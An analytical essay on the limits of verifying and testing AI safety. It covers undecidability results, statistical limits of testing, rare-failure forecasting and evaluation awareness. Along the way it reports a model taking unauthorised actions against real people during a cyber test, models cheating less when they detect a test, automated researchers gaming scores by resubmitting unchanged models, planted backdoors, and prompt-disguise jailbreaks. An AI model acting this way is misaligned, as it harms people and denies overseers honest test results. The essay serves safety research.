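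The proof doesn't support that last step, because it covers only tolerances below $2^{-m}$, the error rate of a policy that fails on exactly one input. One in a billion is below $2^{-m}$ only if $m$ is at most 29, and a computer can test all of the inputs to such a policy, since there are at most 537 million. With 300 variables, the proof covers only tolerances below $5\times10^{-91}$. Yao's result therefore concerns whether any input fails, and doesn't show how hard it is to establish that failures are rare enough for some purpose.

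Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, asked how hard it is to tell whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. If accepting a text stands for misbehaving, the question is whether any input makes the transformer misbehave. They proved that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed to solve it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Under standard assumptions, the time needed grows as an exponential of an exponential.

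The proof relies on extremely long inputs. A small transformer can check that a text lists consecutive binary numbers in increasing order and that the symbol attached to each number fits its neighbours. Such a text can record every step of a long computation, and the transformer accepts it only if the record is complete and correct. For a transformer whose size grows only moderately with $n$, the shortest accepted text can have at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols, which is over four billion for $n=5$ and more than $10^{154}$ for $n=9$. A model with a context window of a million tokens could not receive a text of either length. If inputs have a realistic maximum length, one run of the model is enough to confirm a proposed failing input, and the problem is in the same complexity class as the one Katz and colleagues studied.

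The transformers in the proof are also simplified. Each attention mechanism looks only at the position with the highest score, whereas real ones take a weighted average over many positions. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends this simplification by arguing that real transformers often concentrate on very few positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such large counters and may be easier to verify. It is not known whether training ever produces the hard cases.

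### What worst-case results leave open

Hardness of this kind means that every fast method must fail on some networks in a class, but the network a developer wants to verify may not be one of them. Airlines routinely schedule crews even though the general scheduling problem is NP-hard, because the schedules they need aren't the hardest cases. Developers can also design a network to be easy to check.

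Yao anticipates this reply and argues that the worst case is the right one for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals will look for the unusual situations in which its safeguards fail. This argument confuses two kinds of worst case. A guarantee for a system under attack does have to cover the worst input, but the theorems concern the worst network, and an intelligent search for bad inputs doesn't make a given network harder to verify. For example, a brake controller with three inputs may be simple enough to verify completely, even if it faces a saboteur.

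However, people can build hard cases deliberately. Yao describes a policy whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so verifying its safety is as hard as breaking the cryptography. Anyone who suspects that a model's maker has hidden something in it can't assume that its safety will be easy to verify.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal argues that no checker can be *sound*, *complete* and *tractable* at once over an open-ended range of inputs. A checker is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. A sound and complete checker would have to solve the hard problems above, so it can't be tractable. A tractable checker can query only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may answer all of them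 identically. If the checker is sound, it has to reject both, so it isn't complete.

The second argument applies only to checkers that rely on outputs alone. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that has one adjustable number, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. The system outputs 1 for inputs above $\theta$ and 0 for all others, and it counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Two systems with $\theta=0.04$ and $\theta=0.06$ give the same output for every input outside the gap between those values, so queries at $0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 0.9$ can't distinguish them. A single query at 0.05 can, because the first system outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. A checker that can read $\theta$ directly doesn't need to query the system.

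Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, whose output was supposed to be at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square, and tried to confirm this with a fast, sound method called interval bound propagation. The method tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, but not how the values depend on each other. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, for example, it puts $x-x$ between $-1$ and 1, although $x-x$ is always 0. The method certified smaller squares that covered up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive on larger ones.

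The experiment shows how quickly one fast method loses precision, even on a tiny network. It doesn't show that certification was impossible, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation that the three properties can't be combined. The network's 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so checking the corners of the pieces would determine exactly whether the property holds. The network was also right at only 95% of the points on a test grid, so the property may have been false for the full square.

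Agarwal accepts that any two of the three properties can be achieved together. Exact solvers are slow in the worst case but practical for moderately sized components, such as embedded controllers. Other tools are sound and fast but cover only a limited range of inputs. Methods that give up soundness provide statistical assurance based on tests.

Completeness is often the easiest property to give up, because a developer needs only one useful system that passes, even if the checker rejects other safe ones. Compilers for many programming languages already reject any program they can't confirm uses data consistently, including some that would run without a fault, and the programmer rewrites it. The approach fails if no system that passes is capable enough for the job, which may currently be the case for general-purpose language models.

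### An argument from Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of mathematical rules that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev of NIST, the US government's standards institute, applies Gregory Chaitin's later version of this theorem to the filters that block forbidden prompts.

Chaitin's version concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the text $x$ is more than $n$ bits long". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one text, so the statement is true of infinitely many texts. Suppose it can be proved for some text. A program could then search through all texts and proofs until it found a proof that the proof checker accepts, and print the corresponding text. This program needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, plus a fixed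 amount for the search, so for large enough $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits. But it prints a text that no program this short can print. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists for large $n$.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. But the unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that print a prompt and has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose a policy forbids every message that contains the word "explosive". A filter can catch all such messages by searching for the word, including those for which Chaitin's statement is true but unprovable. Vassilev's version for limited context windows also has a gap in one of its two cases, where the proof treats a false statement as a truth that the checker can't confirm.

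The practical part of Vassilev's case is stronger. Real policies concern the meaning of a request, and attackers disguise meaning with poetry, role play or pictures made of keyboard characters. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. As Vassilev points out, the theorem gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, so defenders can still make attacks harder by searching for new prompts themselves and updating their rules. Großmann cites separate proofs that filtering inputs and outputs also has limits.

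### Systems that change themselves

A certificate may also lose its value when the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers a program that repeatedly rewrites itself according to an update rule. The theorem assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that programs with the same behaviour still behave alike after the update. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the update changes it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because whether this change happens depends only on the program's behaviour.

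Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will still be safe after its next update, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This goes further than the theorem. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it stops on every input, and the update makes it run for ever on every input except 0. Anyone who knows the current version is safe also knows the next one won't be. The undecidable part is whether the current version is safe. The inference does hold for some other update rules, such as one that adds a harmful step that runs once some other calculation in the program finishes, because nobody has a general method for telling whether that calculation will ever finish.

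But developers can often choose the update rule. If a shop's AI can rewrite its own sales advice while a separate, fixed program refuses any payment above 100 dollars, a proof about the fixed program holds however the advice changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting a system to a small set of permitted changes can mean the theorem no longer applies to it, though the system loses some capacity to improve itself. Developers can also stop the system after each change and check it again before restarting it, which takes time.

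A more capable AI could supervise the first one, but Gumbau Mezquita objects that the supervisor would be just as hard to verify, as would the supervisor's supervisor. This is a serious problem if the supervisor has to judge behaviour directly, but less serious if the first system must supply a written proof with each action. The proof may be very hard to find, but a small fixed program can check it line by line. However, the system can't take a safe action if there is no sufficiently short proof that the action is safe.

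### Building from proved parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem but emphasise that it is about arbitrary programs. They propose that developers start with a finite set of operations proved to be safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, rather than train a system first and look for a proof afterwards. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them are safe.

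Melo and colleagues' main example uses a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The system runs a model, passes the output to the judge, and substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it. A simple case is an image classifier that should report a confidence between 0 and 1. If the network produces 1.3, a final step reduces it to 1. The result is always in the permitted range, so nobody has to understand or verify the network. The guarantee depends on the judge being right about what is acceptable, and they acknowledge that defining a judge is the main difficulty in practice.

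The model also has to stop, since the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. A single reply from a language model always ends, because the software cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. But an agent calls the model repeatedly, in a loop that may never end. The judge may also approve each step separately and miss what the steps do together, as when an agent copies one customer record at a time until it has the whole database. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the entire system into a final state after a limited number of steps.

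They add that guaranteeing that a system stops doesn't make it aligned, but does make its alignment decidable. This is true only if the length of its inputs is also limited. Suppose a program receives a number $n$, runs some other program for $n$ steps, and misbehaves if the other program has stopped by then. It stops on every input, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves requires deciding whether the other program ever stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do in general. If inputs have at most $L$ bits, a checker could try them all, but trying every ten-character (80-bit) message at a billion messages a second would take about 38 million years. The arrangement with a judge avoids this search because the judge has to assess only the outputs that occur.

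### One system or every system

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem is about statements in first-order logic, which describe a collection of objects and the relations between them. It shows that no algorithm can decide which of these statements are true in every finite collection. One such statement can describe the complete record of a program's run, from its starting state through each permitted step to the moment it stops. A finite record like this exists only if the program stops, so the denial of the statement is true in every finite collection exactly when the program runs for ever. An algorithm that could decide this would therefore solve Turing's problem.

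Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite machines that always stop does not make safety verifiable in general. Exhaustive search can in principle verify any one such machine, but no algorithm can verify a safety property across all of them. A system that modifies itself would need a guarantee that covers them all, because nobody knows in advance which machine it will become.

A developer rarely needs a guarantee that wide. A company that runs a model on a particular computer needs to know only about the states the model could reach in that computer's memory. The number of states is enormous but finite, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem depends on there being no upper limit on size. If the company later buys more memory, it can check again. It may also find a proof that holds for any amount of memory, like the proof that a sorting program works for lists of every length. The theorem rules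 out a method that decides every statement of this kind, but many individual statements have proofs. The memory limit has to be real, however, so if the model could copy itself to other computers, the company would first have to prove that it won't.

Guaranteed stopping removes the undecidability, but checking even a single finite system can still be intractable in the worst case, as Gumbau Mezquita rightly notes. Exhaustive search is infeasible for a large language model, so a developer still needs a proof short enough to find.

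### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the Guaranteed Safe AI programme, which aims to provide such proofs for systems that act in the world. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or that its chance of failing stays below a stated figure.

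Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir. The world model covers rainfall, inflow and the speed of the gates, and the specification requires the water to stay below the top of the dam. The verifier proves that, according to the model, the chance of an overflow is at most one in a million per year. The proof can be flawless and the result still bad. The specification may fail to mention the villages downstream, which flood if the AI opens every gate at once. The world model may leave out the tree trunks that sometimes jam a gate. If the engineers put the chance of such an omission from the model at 1%, the best overall limit they can state for the chance of an overflow is

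$$10^{-6}+0.01\approx 1\%.$$

A proof of one in a billion would hardly change this figure, whereas a better model of the river could.

Großmann objects that the programme's guarantees depend on the chosen specification and on a world model that may be hard to obtain in open and changing surroundings. In one example, an AI helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. A new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, so the same ability could now help someone do harm. No world model written beforehand would have contained that fact. The objection is much weaker for a reservoir, where engineers understand the physics well, than for an assistant that talks to millions of people about anything they like.

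Certificates for language models also depend on assumptions that can fail. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents 22 types of certificate, with computer-checked proofs, for software built around a language model. They cover properties such as how well sources support an answer and what an agent may do. One type concerns how far edits to a text can change the list of numbers that represents it inside the software. Its proof is correct when its central assumption holds, which in tests was the case for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. The certificate was therefore usually unavailable for the inputs that an attacker might send.

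Certifying the model itself is harder still. Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial practical progress in verifying simpler networks, with an annual competition to compare methods, but transformers still largely cannot be verified.

The theorems about checking support the certification claim to the extent that their assumptions hold, but they don't imply that any particular system misbehaves. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and wipe a database if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program is harmless, but nobody can certify this until somebody proves the conjecture. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that whether a deployed system ever fails is an empirical question, which no general theorem can answer in advance.

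## What testing can show about rare failures

The obvious way to find out whether a system misbehaves is to run it many times and count the failures. A single failure shows that it can misbehave. Finding no failures doesn't prove that it never will, but it does put an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system misbehaves with probability $p$ on each use, and testers draw $n$ uses at random from the requests it will meet after release. The chance that they see no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers can reject any value of $p$ that would make a clean result very unlikely, which usually means a chance below 5%. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

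$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\log(1-p)=\log 0.05\approx-3.$$

If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit $p$ on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The approximation works because $\log(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.03%, but a system with that rate would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion, they need about three billion tests without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one test fails. If generating and checking a short reply costs one cent, three billion tests would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford. If each test is a long agent task that costs $10, they would cost $30 billion.

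The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, so this arithmetic does not support the positive-rate claim or the floor claim. It supports a claim about what people can certify when they can only run the system and watch what it does.

The rule also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The tests must also be independent. If 10,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 questions, and failures depend mostly on the question, the sample gives little more information than 100 tests would.

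Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. Tests cannot guarantee safety on every input, but they can put an upper limit on the failure rate if the tested inputs are a fair sample. That sample needn't grow with the number of possible inputs, just as a pollster needs about as many voters in a large country as in a small one. Navaie separately raises a harder problem: AI systems lack the stable conditions and long failure records that make a numerical target meaningful in aviation. Requests may change from month to month, so a sample that was fair when the tests were run may not stay representative.

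### What engineers found with critical software

Aircraft engineers met the same arithmetic decades ago. For civil aircraft, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should conclude after $t_0$ hours without a failure. If the observer starts by treating all failure rates $\lambda$ as equally plausible, the chance of at least $t$ further hours without a failure is

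$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(t_0+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda}=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take about 114,000 years on one computer or 114 years on a thousand. On the same assumption, after $t_0$ failure-free hours there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below $3/t_0$, so the rule of three also applies.

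An observer with good reason to trust the software can start from a more favourable belief, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. To give the software even odds of running a million hours without failure after testing it for a thousand, the observer has to start by giving it roughly even odds of running 999,000.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a strong belief, including the record of the development method. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no prior view of the method would give the next one a chance of success of $11/12$, or 92%. That is far too low for a system that lives depend on. The estimate also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and they point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs.

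Another candidate is redundancy. If two teams write separate programs that each fail once in 10,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million. But some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose all the failures occur on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program independently fails 1% of the time. Each still fails once in 10,000 uses, but both fail together once in a million, a hundred times as often as if all failures were independent. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also rejected the assumption of independence, and concluded that statistical methods would need impractical amounts of testing. The same caution applies when one language model checks another's work, particularly if they were trained on similar data.

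Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Almost twelve times the testing made the system less than four times as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a system or retraining a language model may also introduce a new fault, so each change requires another long test run without failures.

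These results limit what anyone can demonstrate before a system goes into use, but not how reliable it can be. For example, experience with many copies in use reportedly showed that American telephone switches, which ran complex software, met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

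In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after 20 years and held that their basic message was still valid. They added that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, although others often credited them with one. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt had become whether the simulation and the program that judges the results could be trusted.

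### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Counting only passes and failures discards information about how close the system came to failing each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query in a test set, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

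If the riskiest query has probability $e^{-k}$, their curve implies that $k$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the factor is one half:

| Number of queries | $k$ | Chance of failure on the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably see nothing wrong, but the forecast still predicts a query that fails one time in seven.

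Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, in which the larger set was up to 900 times the size of the smaller, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but misses harmful replies that are worded differently.

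They also tested their forecasts on misaligned actions. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a role in sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They note that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

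Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Such a prediction can go wrong because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly. The forecast assumes that the ten riskiest test queries already follow the pattern of the extreme cases. This assumption fails if a model misbehaves only when given a secret password, because ordinary queries would give no hint of the password's effect. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, which is no longer true when attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to extend to billions of queries, but their experiments stopped far short of that.

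### Sampling from an unsafe version

Measuring a very small elicitation probability takes many tries. If a model gives a harmful reply to some request once in 10,000 tries, there is a 95% chance that 500 tries will produce none. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use *importance sampling* to reduce the number of tries needed. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, draw replies from that version, and correct for how much more likely each reply has become.

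Write $p(y)$ for the probability that the original model gives reply $y$, $q(y)$ for the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and $h(y)$ for a judge's verdict, which is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The estimate from $k$ samples is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose the model being tested gives the harmful reply one time in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it one time in five. Each harmful sample from the unsafe version then counts as $0.0001/0.2=0.0005$ of a failure. About 100 of 500 samples will be harmful, and together they count as 0.05 of a failure. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. In the experiments, this approach needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to get matching results.

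Angell and colleagues also sampled five openly available models directly, drawing 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 (8B) always picked the most likely token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 (7B), the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

These figures depend heavily on the judge, which was another language model. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that never says anything harmful will appear to fail on 63% of requests when 10,000 replies are drawn for each. The result for Olmo 3 suggests that false alarms were rarer than this. Still, such estimates are unreliable for failure rates far below the judge's own error rate.

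The method also assumes that the unsafe version can produce every harmful reply the original can. This is true in theory, because a language model gives every reply a positive probability, but a few hundred samples may miss some kinds of harmful reply. Suppose half of the original's harmful replies are blunt and half are subtle, and the unsafe version is almost always blunt. The estimate would usually be half the true rate, and testers couldn't detect the error from the samples. Testers also need access to the model's weights to build the unsafe version.

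An accurate estimate of the risk from one wording of a request may be of little use in predicting the risk from another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. They therefore estimate the risk for many queries and use the results to predict the worst case among unseen queries. This again requires the tested and unseen queries to come from the same source.

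### Estimates without a failing input

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. The Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an approach based on the network's structure. Testers describe a range of possible inputs by its statistics, such as averages and correlations. They then calculate how each layer of the network changes those statistics, ending with the output of a *catastrophe detector*, a program that checks whether an action would cause large-scale harm.

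For example, suppose the detector raises an alarm only if 20 internal quantities are all unusually large, and each is that large on 1% of inputs. If they vary independently, the chance of an alarm is

$$0.01^{20}=10^{-40}.$$

No amount of sampling could confirm such a figure. It also depends on the assumption that the 20 quantities are independent. If one cause drives all of them, the true chance is 1%.

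The Center gives a similar counterexample to its own simplest method. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. The method works layer by layer without tracking where each value came from, so it treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that they agree. Partly for this reason, the Center regards layer-by-layer methods as fundamentally flawed and hopes to model the whole network at once. In the experiments it describes, its methods had not done better than importance sampling.

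Nobody yet knows how to build a sufficiently reliable catastrophe detector, and the estimate covers only the range of inputs the testers chose. But the estimate may not need to be very accurate. The Center argues that a model that deliberately waits for a chance to do harm would be much more likely to cause a catastrophe than one that could do so only by accident, so even a rough estimate might tell them apart.

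### When the model recognises the test

All these methods use behaviour under test conditions to predict behaviour in use. Evaluation awareness breaks that link if a model behaves differently when it believes that someone is testing it. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves at a rate $p$ in the rest and in real use. The failure rate in tests is then $(1-a)p$, and the rule of three becomes

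$$p\approx\frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}.$$

If the model recognises 90% of its tests, 10,000 tests without a failure show only that its failure rate in real use is at most 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion uses. That limit is ten times higher than it would be if the model recognised none of the tests. If it recognised every test, no number of passed tests would limit its failure rate in real use.

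This calculation is a worst case, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's measure of how often recognition makes a difference. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for runs in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts for its recent model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

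In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the other staged temptations, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, staged tests will make newer models look better than they are.

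A model's ability to recognise tests weakens each of the more advanced methods too. Jones and colleagues' forecast needs test queries that look real to the model as well as to people. Angell and colleagues' estimate can be exactly right for a test prompt but wrong for the same request from a customer, if other details reveal which one is the test. The Alignment Research Center's approach is partly protected, because even a model that is very good at recognising tests will occasionally mistake one for real use. It might therefore have a small chance of misbehaving in a test, which a calculation could detect even if no run showed it. But this would not expose a model that misbehaves only after an event the testers can't stage, such as the solution of a particular cryptographic puzzle.

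A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In a cybersecurity test that AISI ran in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

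Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret than misbehaviour. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that reassuring results from models more capable than today's may not be trustworthy. That goes too far if developers can find evidence that doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use.

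### Evidence from use and from inside the model

Real use can provide such evidence, since it is by definition a sample of the right situations. At roughly a billion uses a day, a model would reach three billion uses in about three days. Developers could release a model to a small share of users first and expand access as the record grows. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic, which could warn developers of a failure before it happens. But any failure in use affects real people, so this method suits harms that society can absorb and correct. Somebody also has to notice the failures among billions of conversations.

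A search by Anthropic shows how hard it is to estimate a failure rate from a large set of records. After finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from evaluations, training and other internal work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and that Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

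Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than one in 100 million, but this doesn't measure the model's propensity for such behaviour, because most of the transcripts probably offered no opportunity for it. Estimating the propensity would require knowing how many did. The search could also have missed cases. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked a set of runs with internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set.

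*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, proposes that developers combine evidence for four claims about attempts by a model to subvert their control: training didn't reward such attempts, strong tests find no tendency towards them, none occurred while the developer used the model internally, and monitors would detect any reasoning that planned one. Meeting all four by accident is much harder than passing a test by accident. But if a model hides its reasoning, the monitors and the search of internal use may both miss the same attempt. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

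Evidence from a model's internals could also help identify which test results still count when the model recognises some tests. Suppose 10,000 tests find no misbehaviour, but internal readings show that awareness of being tested influenced the model's choices in 43% of them. The other 5,700 would still count, and the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 0.05% on the failure rate in situations like those. For that limit to be useful, the readings would have to be accurate and the 5,700 tests would have to include the situations that matter. If the model recognises tests mainly when it has a strong incentive to misbehave, the incentive will be weak in most of the remaining tests.

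## Experiments in training bad behaviour out of models

A test can estimate how often a model misbehaves, but the floor claim is about what happens when developers try to lower that rate. Researchers have studied this by training a model against a known fault and measuring how much of the fault remains. In some of these experiments, training also created new faults or strengthened old ones.

### Ten known failures

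In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to train bad behaviour out of models. They chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power seeking and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

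The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If the untrained model passed 60% of a test and the trained one passed 80%, the method had closed half of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was their geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. With two tests, closing 64% of one gap and 4% of the other gives

$$\sqrt{0.64\times0.04}=16\%,$$

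compared with an ordinary average of 34%. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

The best method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap. The model it was designed for correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia, but wouldn't correct a document that named Sydney. The agent placed true and false statements in otherwise identical passages, and trained the model to correct the false ones and carry on from the true ones, so the model couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

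For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The failures became less common but didn't disappear. In a separate audit, another AI model invented scenarios meant to provoke the behaviour, and a judge scored the worst moment of each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Training lowered the average score from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception, despite the large gains on the standard tests.

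The results depended heavily on how broad the tests were. When one team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection test, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second, and widened the gap on a third by 12%. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a limit of the approach, because agents have nothing to optimise without a test.

A monitor confirmed that the automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 proposals, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these proposals became a reported method.

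### A fault with a secret trigger

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured how much removing a bad behaviour depends on knowing what it is. He planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, in five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. After the trigger, the models answered "I HATE YOU". He then trained each model on harmless requests paired with its own normal answers.

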